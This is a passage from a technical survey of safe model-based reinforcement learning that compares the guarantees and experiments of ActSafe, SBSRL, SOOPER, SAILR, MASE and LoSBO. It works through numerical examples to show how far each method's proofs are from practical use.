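$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the safe set, and $\sigma_{n-1}$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty. The algorithm is optimistic about where the policy will take the agent and pessimistic about its cost. As the uncertainty shrinks, the pessimistic costs fall and more policies enter the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward within the safe set. It has a separate first stage because, as with SafeOpt, seeking reward alone can stall.

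As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs is within budget. After enough episodes, the final policy's return is also within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy an ideal learner could certify in $H$ expansions if it knew all expected costs to within $\varepsilon$. The required number of episodes contains the factor $(H+1)T^6/\varepsilon^2$. With episodes of $T=100$ steps, $T^6$ alone is a trillion, so the theorem shows that exploration ends but doesn't provide a practical stopping point.

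As and colleagues say that the algorithm is difficult to implement as stated. Their practical version drops the distance term and accepts any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within budget, much like the drone's version of SafeOpt. They describe the resulting set as a subset of the original, which is not true in general, because a policy can pass the new test without being close to any certified policy. Such a policy is still safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models, because its pessimistic cost is then an upper bound on its true cost.

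They tested this version with Gaussian processes on a pendulum with a limit on its rotation speed and on a cart-pole with a limit on the cart's position. To approximate the worst plausible model, they simulated each plan several times with random draws from the predictions and took the highest cost. ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, but its caution lowered its final reward. A version that used only the mean prediction incurred costs, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint.

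### From Gaussian processes to camera images

To learn from camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of recurrent neural networks. Each network compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The algorithm no longer searches for the worst plausible model. It adds a penalty for the networks' disagreement $\sigma_n$ to the predicted cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\right]$$

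With a large enough $\lambda$ and a calibrated model, this sum would be a pessimistic bound. For Gaussian processes, Vignola and colleagues prove an undiscounted version with $\lambda = TC_{\max}\beta/\sigma$, where $\beta$ again sets the width of the intervals. With $T = 100$, $C_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,000. An uncertainty of 0.001 per step would then add 500 to the predicted cost, although no policy's total cost can exceed 100. The image-based version has no guarantee because As and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by experiment, so its caution depends on tuning, as with the safety critics.

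The policy network had 750,000 parameters. The main tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. Each task had ten training runs of 5 million steps. In the first 200,000 steps of each run, the agent collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. This is like practice under supervision, according to As and colleagues, who argue that a randomly initialised network cannot be safe without some prior knowledge.

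After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the constraint much less than two earlier image-based methods, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, and the standard constrained learner CPO. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The results for a four-legged robot were similar, although the experimenters left out the box-pushing task because none of the comparison methods could solve it. In versions of the tasks where reward was rare, ActSafe did far better than a learner that pursued only reward and exceeded the budget just once.

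As in the MICE experiments, however, the budget allows some harm in every episode. This could total 120,000 units of cost over the 4,800 episodes after the warm-up.

Some of the safety came from the optimiser rather than the model. ActSafe updates its policy with a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches the budget. When another standard method for constrained problems replaced the barrier, the agent repeatedly exceeded the budget despite having the same warm-up data. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then continued in another with different motors and floor damping. Without the barrier and the uncertainty penalty, the transfer was not always safe.

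Restricting exploration can also save time. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after 1 million steps of exploration. OPAX failed after 1 million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million, because it also explored unsafe states that were no use for the task.

### Replacing the worst case with samples

SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, avoids the search for the worst plausible model in a different way. Before learning begins, it draws $M$ complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process. A policy qualifies in episode $n$ only if it is safe under every one of them, with some margin to spare:

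$$J_c(\pi,f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad \text{for } m = 1,\dots,M$$

The proof requires at least one of these functions to be within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, in each state variable. The algorithm doesn't need to know which one it is. The true cost of a policy can then exceed its cost under that function by at most

$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

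where $d_x$ is the number of state variables. The reasoning is the same as for ActSafe's distance. An error of $\zeta$ can occur at each of the $T$ steps, and each time it might affect up to $TC_{\max}$ of future cost. The $T^2$ comes from multiplying the two.

As data arrive, SBSRL clips each sampled function to the current Gaussian process interval. Suppose a car's true next position is 0.42 and the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.5. Clipping changes a prediction of 0.7 to 0.5 and leaves a prediction of 0.45 unchanged. If the interval contains the true value, clipping never moves a prediction further from it, so a function that was close to the truth remains close.

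Clipping can still raise the predicted cost of a particular policy, so SBSRL's safe set, unlike SafeOpt's, may lose policies. The proof guarantees only that the safe seed stays certified. Losing policies matters less here than it would for an agent that must be able to return to known safe states, because after a reset the agent can always run a policy from the seed.

### How many samples the proof needs

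Two numbers determine whether this guarantee is usable, the margin and the number of samples. Suppose there are four state variables, episodes last 100 steps, $C_{\max} = 1$ and the noise is 0.1. With $\zeta = 0.001$, the margin is

$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{0.001\cdot 2\cdot 10{,}000}{0.1} = 200$$

The highest possible cost of an episode is 100, so no policy could qualify. A margin of 1 would require $\zeta = 0.000005$.

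The number of samples follows from a theorem by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. Consider first how likely a random function from a zero-mean Gaussian process is to stay within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. This probability can be written as $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$, and $\phi$ is the *small-ball exponent*. The true dynamics are not zero, but if they differ from the prior mean by a function of RKHS norm at most $B$, the probability of landing close to them is smaller by a factor of at most $e^{B^2/2}$. All $d_x$ state variables must be close at once, so the probability for a whole sample is at least

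$$p = e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}$$

The chance that all $M$ samples miss is at most $(1-p)^M$. For this to be no more than $\delta$, the algorithm needs

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With four state variables, $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the results are:

| Small-ball exponent | Probability that one sample is close | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 8,900 |
| 1 | 0.000006 | 490,000 |
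| 5 | $7\times10^{-13}$ | $4\times10^{12}$ |

An exponent of zero would mean that every random function stays within $\zeta$ of zero, so even the first row is too favourable. The exponent also grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, so a smaller margin requires many more samples. For the common squared-exponential kernel, the exponent is at most a constant times $(\ln(1/\zeta))^{1+k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs. With five inputs, reducing $\zeta$ from 0.001 to 0.000005 makes this upper bound 30 times as large.

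The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five networks with ensembles. Even with an exponent of zero, the formula guarantees only a 1% chance that one of 30 samples is close enough. Vignola and colleagues call their bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

A plausible reason is that the proof requires a sample that is close to the truth everywhere, but keeping one policy safe only requires some sample that doesn't underestimate that policy's cost. If each of five models had an independent 50% chance of underestimating it, all five would do so only 3% of the time. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the optimiser tends to pick policies whose cost the models underestimate, as with the safety critics, and networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. A later section discusses whether their disagreement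 can be trusted.

### Errors that persist and errors that cancel

Drawing complete functions also avoids some unnecessary caution, because each sampled function has one fixed error in each state. Similarly, if the real car slides further than expected in some corner, it will do so every time. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues instead allow the model's error to take whichever direction is worst at each step. No single function could be wrong in all these ways, so the ellipsoids become larger than necessary. In an example with a car, Prajapat and colleagues used 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples to calculate the region it might reach.

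However, the main Gaussian process experiments with SBSRL drew a new random error at every step, as ActSafe's had done, instead of using complete functions. This is faster but tends to be too optimistic because the errors partly cancel. For example, if errors simply add up and the typical error is 0.01 per step, a persistent error grows to 1 after 100 steps, while independent errors typically add up to only 0.1.

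Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this shortcut, and they compared it with two methods that draw complete functions. On the pendulum, all three methods avoided violations in five runs. On the cart-pole, the shortcut and the method from the proof had no violations. The third method, which draws new functions from the updated Gaussian process in each episode, had very small violations, averaging 0.006 in the worst episode. On these two tasks, the shortcut made little difference to safety or rewards.

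### Exploration as a constraint

ActSafe's first stage uses whole episodes for exploration, even if a rewarding policy would have produced equally useful data. Many other methods add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, but then someone has to choose the weight of the bonus. Suppose one policy has a predicted reward of 50 and an uncertainty of 3, and another has a predicted reward of 40 and an uncertainty of 6. With a weight of 5, the second policy scores higher, at 70 to 65. If the designer measures reward in units a tenth as large, the first policy scores higher, at 515 to 430.

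SBSRL instead maximises reward among the certified policies whose expected total uncertainty is at least some threshold. In the example, a threshold of 4 selects the second policy whatever the units of reward. If the most rewarding certified policy already meets the threshold, the constraint has no effect. Once no certified policy meets it, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the certified policy with the highest predicted reward.

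The threshold in the proof is

$$d_\sigma = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma}{2\,G_{\max}T\beta}$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the larger of the highest reward and the highest cost per step. If the total uncertainty of every certified policy is below this threshold, the model predicts their rewards to within $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $G_{\max} = 1$ and the other values as before, the threshold is 0.0001 for a whole episode, or one millionth per step. Repeated measurements of one state and action reduce the uncertainty to roughly $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, so reaching one millionth would take about ten billion of them.

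The experimenters therefore chose the threshold by hand and kept it fixed. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a near-optimal policy in fewer episodes than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration. If they set the threshold too high, no certified policy could satisfy it, so the constraint soon switched off and the agent behaved as if it had none. A poor choice slows learning, but the safety guarantee holds for any threshold.

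Prajapat and colleagues use a similar constraint in their method for learning without resets, but add a stopping rule that depends on the task. The method compares the reward that its best certified plan is sure to earn with the highest reward that any plausible model would allow. It stops once the two are close, even if parts of the dynamics are still unknown, much as SNO-MDP does.

### A race car and five benchmarks

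SBSRL stayed within its cost limit in every episode of five runs on both the pendulum and the cart-pole, and achieved nearly optimal reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks.

The remote-controlled race car from the first section required neural networks. Its state has only seven variables, but the network also needs recent measurements and commands because of delays in the motors and the tracking system. The car had to drive around a stack of tyres to a target. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving. Vignola and colleagues trained the networks on these data and then let the car learn for 75 episodes, in three separate runs.

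SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within budget throughout. A comparison run that constrained only the average prediction started from the same networks but incurred higher costs. The experiment is more convincing than a simulated benchmark because the car was safe from its first recorded step. But it involved only one car and one obstacle, and three runs can't rule out a rare failure.

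Vignola and colleagues also tested the ensemble version on five simulated tasks with a navigating robot, a race car, a humanoid, a cart-pole and a four-legged robot. The initial data came from a mediocre and possibly unsafe policy. For each task, they trained five initial models on the same data and continued learning five times from each, for a total of 25 runs. SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode and achieved higher reward than SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues that hands control to a cautious policy when necessary. MBPO, a standard model-based method without such safeguards, exceeded the budget on some tasks. Constraining only the average prediction gave similar rewards but less reliable safety. On the cart-pole, larger ensembles stayed further below the budget and achieved slightly lower reward.

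The theorems for both algorithms apply only to versions that use Gaussian processes and that nobody could run in full. Vignola and colleagues call their ensemble version a heuristic.

| Version | Model | Substitute for the worst case | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, theorem | Gaussian process | None (considers every plausible model) | Proof |
| ActSafe, pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process | Worst of several random simulations | No cost in ten episodes |
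| ActSafe, images | Ensemble | Tuned penalty for disagreement | Fewer violations than other methods |
| SBSRL, theorem | Gaussian process | $M$ sampled functions and a margin | Proof |
| SBSRL, pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process | 30 random simulations | No violations in five runs per task |
| SBSRL, race car and benchmarks | Ensemble | Five networks | Within budget in 3 runs on the car and 25 per simulated task |

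### Policies on the far side of a gap

A set of safe policies can have separate parts, like the two regions of safe settings that GoSafe was designed for. A car might pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, while every policy in between hits it. If the safe seed contains only policies that pass on the left, ActSafe's original rule can never certify one that passes on the right. Policies whose actions lie between those of the left and right policies are closer to the left one than the right one is, so the rule would have to certify them too, including those that hit the obstacle.

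A rule based on each policy's own predicted cost doesn't have this limitation. While the car passes on the left, it collects data about its steering and tyres. If the car's handling is the same everywhere in the model, these data may be enough to certify passing on the right. If the model allows handling to differ at every position, the right-hand side remains uncertain, and the car stays on the left.

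The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues and the exploration theorem of Prajapat and colleagues cover only safe policies that are connected to the seed. The certification rules of both methods may still accept policies that are not connected to it, and these are as safe as any others the rules accept, provided that the model's error bounds also hold for them.

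## Handing control to a fallback policy in time

ActSafe and SBSRL certify a policy before an episode begins, so the certificate must cover everything the policy might do in that episode. An algorithm can also decide during the episode when to hand over control. Suppose engineers already have a cautious policy that performs poorly but stays within budget, perhaps one trained in a simulator. The learner may then take any actions as long as this *fallback policy* could still take over and finish the episode within budget. GoSafe's switch to a certified controller setting works in a similar way.

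Wendl and colleagues built their algorithm, SOOPER, on this idea. Its safe set consists of all situations from which the fallback could finish within budget, where a situation includes the cost so far. The set is implicit, so SOOPER stores no list of safe states or policies. This is a form of returnability, in which the agent must always have a way out that keeps the total cost within budget.

### The switching rule

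At step $t$, the learner proposes an action $a_t$. SOOPER adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate $Q_c$ of the cost to come if the agent takes this action and the fallback controls everything after it:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and, in the safety proof, keeps control until the episode ends.

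Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the budget is 10, and a car has a discounted cost of 4 by step 50. The cost to come, discounted from step 50, is then multiplied by $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. The learner proposes to pass close to a stack of tyres, and the pessimistic estimate of the cost of doing so and then handing over to the fallback is 8. The total is $4 + 0.605\cdot 8 = 8.84$, which is within the budget, so the car may go ahead. A tighter line with a pessimistic cost to come of 11 would bring the total to 10.66, and the fallback would take over.

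The handover comes in time because each action is tested before it is taken. If a proposed action fails, the previous one passed, so the fallback could take over within budget from the state that action was expected to reach. The first step has no earlier test, so the fallback, which serves as the safe seed, must be within budget from the start.

The learner may also visit states that the fallback never would. If the limit on total cost is 10 and the fallback's cost is 2, the learner can incur up to 8 units of cost on more rewarding behaviour.

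### A penalty in place of the worst case

Ideally, the cost to come would be the highest expected cost under any model consistent with the data. Finding that model is intractable, so SOOPER follows the model's mean prediction and adds a penalty for its uncertainty $\sigma_n$, much as the image-based version of ActSafe does:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\right]$$

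The expectation starts from state $s$ and action $a$, with the fallback in control afterwards. Wendl and colleagues prove that this is at least as high as the worst case if the model is calibrated and the weight is

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the scale of the costs, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the model's intervals, and $\sigma$ is the noise. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is there because one wrong prediction could affect all later costs.

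With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, noise of 0.1 and a cost scale of 1, the weight is $99\cdot 60 = 5{,}940$. A model uncertainty of 0.001 adds about 6 to the cost of every step and 594 over an episode. As with the similar penalty in the previous section, this is more than the true cost of any policy.

Such an overestimate is harmless, but it keeps the learner from acting, because the fallback takes over at the first step of every episode. The fallback's driving improves the model along its route. But if the fallback's true cost is 4 and the budget is 10, the uncertainty must fall to about 0.00001 per step before the learner may act. With noise of 0.1, that takes on the order of 100 million measurements of the same state and action.

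Wendl and colleagues do not report the weight they used in the main experiments, but with a value in the thousands the learner would hardly have acted. When they varied the weight on a cart-pole task, higher values kept the cost within the limit more reliably but earned less reward. In practice, users have to choose the weight by experiment, and the proof doesn't cover that choice.

### Risks that the agent survives

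The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within budget in every episode, whatever the learner proposes. It assumes known Lipschitz constants, a norm bound, Gaussian noise, a calibrated model and a fallback that is within budget under every initially plausible model.

The proof appears to have a gap, which matters when harm depends on chance. Suppose the budget is 10 and the fallback would incur no cost from the agent's current state. The learner proposes a manoeuvre that succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise leads to a cost of 50. The expected cost is 5, so the proposal passes the test. If the manoeuvre succeeds, the agent has still incurred no cost, so the learner may propose it again, and the expected cost is again 5. Over three attempts, the chance of a failure is 27%. The expected cost of the episode is then about 13.6 (ignoring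 discounting), which is over budget even though every proposal passed the test.

The rule counts costs that have occurred, but not risks that the agent took and survived. The proof bounds the expected cost of a handover at a step fixed in advance. In practice, the handover tends to come just after bad luck, so the average over all the states the agent could have landed in no longer applies.

One fix would be to reduce the budget by each action's expected extra cost compared with the fallback, even if no harm follows. In the example, the agent could then try the manoeuvre twice, with an expected cost of 9.5.

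The gap should matter little in tasks where outcomes are nearly certain, and there is some evidence that it also matters little in noisier ones. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to ±0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, and SOOPER still met the constraint on all five of their simulated tasks.

### Comparing each action with the backup's

SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, counts risk differently. It compares the proposed action with what a backup policy $\mu$ would do in the same state. If $\bar Q$ is the estimated probability of failure when the backup controls everything afterwards, the backup intervenes whenever

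$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

In the example, each attempt at the manoeuvre raises the probability of failure by 0.1, so any threshold $\eta$ below 0.1 rules it out. If the estimates are exact, each step can add at most $\eta$ to the risk, so the total discounted risk exceeds that of the backup policy by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is one percentage point. The sum includes every step, so it also counts risks that did not lead to failure.

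But under this rule, the agent can't use all of its allowed risk on a single action. Suppose the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure and the backup policy almost never fails. An action that adds 1 percentage point would stay within that limit, but SAILR rejects it at this threshold, whereas SOOPER's rule would allow it.

SAILR makes few assumptions about the environment. Failure must be permanent and earn no reward, and the backup policy must be safe from the initial state, but not necessarily from every other state. The theory requires no smoothness. The final policy also runs without the backup, whereas SOOPER's theorem covers the learner only when it is combined with its switching rule.

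The drawback is a possible loss of reward. If the best policy would trigger an intervention with probability $P$, the learned policy's return may fall short by

$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the reinforcement learning algorithm. With rewards of at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If $P$ is 10%, the bound allows a loss of 20, and from 50% upwards it says nothing. Wendl and colleagues object that no formal condition ensures that interventions become rare over time.

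### A stop button that always works

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) assumes a much stronger fallback. Its algorithm, MASE, has an emergency stop that is certain to return the agent to its initial state from any state. At each step, the agent may only take actions whose pessimistic estimate of immediate cost is at most a threshold $b$. If it reaches a state with no such action, it uses the stop.

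The threshold can change from step to step, which allows MASE to enforce a budget for the whole episode. After a cost of $g$, the allowance $b$ becomes $(b-g)/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an allowance of 2 stays at 2 after a cost of 0.2, because discounting makes later costs count for less. With high probability, the total discounted cost is then within budget in each episode, which is a stricter guarantee than SOOPER's guarantee about the average.

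MASE can give a stronger guarantee because its fallback incurs no safety cost from any state, so the algorithm never has to estimate future cost. The car 20 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s cannot stop in time even with full braking, but MASE's emergency stop would put it back at the start. Wendl and colleagues remark that this amounts to being able to "stop time". A simulator can easily provide such a reset. Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural where a person can step in, but acknowledge that in hazardous places the agent would have to learn its own way back, which they leave to future work. Their version that uses a Gaussian process for safety and deep reinforcement learning for reward had no violations on the Safety Gym tasks they tested, even during training.

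| | SOOPER | SAILR | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes over | Fallback policy | Backup policy | Emergency stop |
| When | Cost so far plus pessimistic cost to come reaches the budget | The action is riskier than the backup's by more than a threshold | No action has a pessimistic cost within the threshold |
| What the learner receives | The fallback's estimated future reward | −1 | A penalty that grows with certainty |
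| What the guarantee limits | Expected total cost | Probability of failure | Cost at each step |

### Planning with an early end

If training ignored these interruptions, the learner would keep proposing actions that lead to them. All three algorithms therefore treat the takeover as the end of the learner's episode, but they differ in what the learner receives.

MASE sets the penalty for a stop by dividing a constant by the uncertainty about the action whose cost it can predict most precisely. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 if that uncertainty is 0.5, and 100 if it is 0.01. Early in training many stops are unnecessary, so a large penalty would discourage the learner from visiting harmless states. As the estimates improve, MASE updates the penalties in its stored data.

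SOOPER trains its learner inside the learned model, where risky behaviour does no damage. A simulated episode ends wherever the switching rule would call the fallback, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the fallback would still earn. If that estimate is 20, a fast line that earns 15 before the takeover is worth 35 in total, again without discounting. The learner would therefore choose a slower line that earns 40 and never triggers the fallback. If the slower line earned only 30, the learner would keep the fast one and accept the takeover. SAILR can't make this distinction because its penalty for a takeover is always −1, however well the fallback drives.

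Ending the episode early also turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which any standard algorithm can solve. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early ending, the agent still had high costs on the cart-pole and race car tasks and did not reach the best safe performance. With the early ending, the agent needed the fallback less and less often. Another variant kept the switching rule but trained the learner with CRPO, a standard method for constrained problems. It was also safe, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward. The safety therefore seems to come from the switching rule, and much of the performance from how the learner plans.

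### One bonus for exploration and expansion

ActSafe spends its first episodes on expansion alone, because seeking reward among certified policies can stall. SOOPER instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward $\tilde r$ of the simulated episodes. Its learner maximises the discounted sum of

$$\tilde r(s,a) + w\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|, \qquad w = w_{\text{explore}} + w_{\text{expand}}$$

The two weights serve different purposes, but they multiply the same uncertainty. Visiting an uncertain state improves the reward estimates and also lowers the fallback's pessimistic cost, which gives the learner more freedom.

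This makes a second theorem possible, about *cumulative regret*. That is the total reward the agent misses by not following the best safe policy from the first episode on:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^N\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big)$$

Here $\bar\pi_n$ is the learner together with the switching rule, and $\Gamma$, which grows slowly with $N$, is the most information the data could yield about the dynamics. If the total shortfall grows more slowly than $N$, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so its agent may perform arbitrarily badly during learning.

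The bound on the average shortfall per episode shrinks only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. The squared-exponential kernel meets this condition because its $\Gamma$ grows like a power of $\ln N$. With five inputs, that power is 6 and the bound contains $(\ln N)^{21}$, so it starts to fall only after about $10^{18}$ episodes.

The bonus weights in the proof are just as extreme. With the numbers used above and every other constant set to 1, the expansion weight $3\eta_n$ is about $6\cdot10^{16}$. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the learner would almost ignore them until the uncertainty fell to around $10^{-16}$. In the regime the theorem describes, SOOPER would therefore behave much like ActSafe's first stage.

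The experiments weighted the exploration bonus so that reward still influenced the agent's behaviour. On the cart-pole, regret was lowest at an intermediate weight. The agent failed to expand its safe region when the bonus was too small, and when it was too large, the agent used its episodes on exploration that didn't bring a benefit in time.

### Where the fallback has never been

The regret theorem also requires that, from every state, the fallback's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is probably the hardest premise to satisfy. The safety argument requires only that the fallback is within budget from the start and that the pessimistic estimates are valid everywhere else.

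Suppose the best route for a car leads through a narrow gap between two stacks of tyres and costs 3. The fallback always drives around both stacks. Its training never included the gap, and if it took over there, it would steer into the tyres at a cost of 30. With a budget of 10, any action that commits the car to the gap should fail the test. The car would stay out even with a perfect model, because the fallback really is dangerous there. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this case. SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those from which the fallback could always take over safely, so the agent stays safe but never learns the best route.

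Now suppose the model wrongly puts the pessimistic cost of the gap at 8, so the test lets the car in. Later, inside the gap, a proposed action fails the test, and control passes to a fallback policy that cannot handle the gap. The car hits the tyres even though the switching rule worked as designed. Something similar happened with Recovery RL, whose recovery policy was already in control in most violations on the block-lifting task. Whether SOOPER avoids this depends on whether the model's uncertainty is large in places that neither policy has visited.

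A trained fallback may not be the safest choice in every state, since its training mostly covers the states it visits itself. A hand-written policy that brakes comes closer, at least for a slow robot on open ground, but it doesn't help the learner with its task. In one experiment, a navigating robot had to reach a target half the usual size. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger target as both its fallback and its starting point. SAILR started from the same policy but used braking as its fallback. It met the constraint but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Two versions that trained the learner from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

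The fallback doesn't have to be good, though. On another navigation task, Wendl and colleagues trained three fallbacks that differed in caution and initial reward. SOOPER reached near-optimal performance from all three without breaking the constraint.

### Five simulated tasks and a race car

The main experiments test whether a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can improve safely in the real environment. The experimenters first trained a cautious policy under altered dynamics for each of five tasks: a navigating robot, a race car, a cart-pole, a walking humanoid and a two-legged walker. For example, the altered race car had no interaction between tyres and ground. The experimenters then continued training under the true dynamics, with five random seeds per task.

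SOOPER was tested against SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which adjusts its penalty for constraint violations during training. All four started from the same policy. Only SOOPER met the constraint on all five tasks, and on each task it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the constraint.

These costs are averages over 128 episodes, so the experiments confirm the kind of safety the theorem guarantees, but an individual episode may have gone over budget. The experiments also used the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks in place of $\sigma_n$, so the proof doesn't apply to these runs.

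SOOPER was also tested with a fallback learned from 2 million recorded transitions of a navigation task, without a simulator. It stayed within the constraint and outperformed the other methods. In another test, the agent's only input was three consecutive greyscale images of the cart-pole, each 64 by 64 pixels. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was the only method to meet the constraint throughout this test. It learned its model on the output of an image network that had been part of the fallback's training, so it did not have to learn to interpret images while learning to meet the constraint.

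The hardware test used the same kind of remote-controlled race car as the SBSRL experiments, with three tyre obstacles in front of the goal. The fallback came from a simulator based on a physical model of the car. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and met the constraint throughout. A second test used a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car. The reward also rose in that test, with no violations over five runs.

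Wendl and colleagues name two limits of the method. The first is that it constrains an expected total, and they would like to extend it to handle states that the agent must avoid with high probability. An expected total is a reasonable measure for a car that may brush against a tyre, but a poor one for a robot that breaks when it falls.

The other limit is that the method learns in episodes and needs a reset after each one. In the safety proof, the fallback keeps control until the episode ends, so without resets the learner would never act again after the first handover.

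## Whether the confidence bounds of a neural network can be trusted

SOOPER's switching rule, like SafeOpt's certification rule, is only as reliable as the error bounds it uses. Trusting these bounds means assuming that the engineer knows how irregular the unknown function can be, and that the bounds hold at every point and in every round at once. Both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks and weak even for Gaussian processes, which have much better theory.

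### The norm bound in practice

SafeOpt's guarantee requires an upper bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that lets an engineer derive a number for $B$ from knowledge of a machine. The norm is larger for more irregular functions, but an engineer can't determine from this whether $B$ should be 5 or 50. Some formulas calculate the norm from function values at finitely many points, but they need exact values and in general give only lower bounds.

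The effect of a wrong guess was tested on 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10. Several versions of SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run and an allowed failure probability $\delta$ of 1%. Performance is the score of the final recommendation, on a scale from 0% (the safety threshold) to 100% (the function's maximum).

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Performance |
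|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm set to 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm set to 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The drone and Mars experiments used a fixed $\beta$ of 2 as a shortcut. The average violation rate of 4% is little reassurance to an engineer, who has only one function to optimise and can't know beforehand whether its rate is much higher. With the correct norm, there were no violations in a million runs, but almost a third of the runs never started. A high guess for the norm is therefore safe but often useless, and nobody knows how large a guess must be to count as high for a particular machine.

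The intervals failed more often than these violations suggest. In a separate test with $\beta = 2$ and 100 random measurements per data set, the true function fell outside its interval at one or more points in 27% of cases.

### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

LoSBO, the last version in the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' alternative. It doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. After measuring $y_{t-1}$ at $x_{t-1}$, it certifies

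$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{x : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h\}$$

where $E$ is the most that noise can change a measurement. If the threshold is 0, $L = 2$ and $E = 0.05$, a measurement of 0.65 means that the true score is at least 0.6, so every setting within a distance of 0.3 is safe.

The guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$, because every trial is certain to be safe if $L$ and $E$ are correct. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified setting to try next, so an engineer can tune $\beta$ and the kernel without risking a failure.

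However, the comparison in the table is generous to LoSBO, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit $L$ from the true function and added 10%. An engineer can't do this, because the true function is unknown in practice. Estimating $L$ from trials doesn't help, because those trials would already have to be safe. The method also requires bounded noise, which rules out Gaussian noise, and it lacks SafeOpt's exploration guarantee. Still, a limit on the slope is easier to justify than a norm bound, at least for controller settings. A moving agent benefits less, because its safety value can be much steeper than its safety margin.

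### Estimating the norm from data

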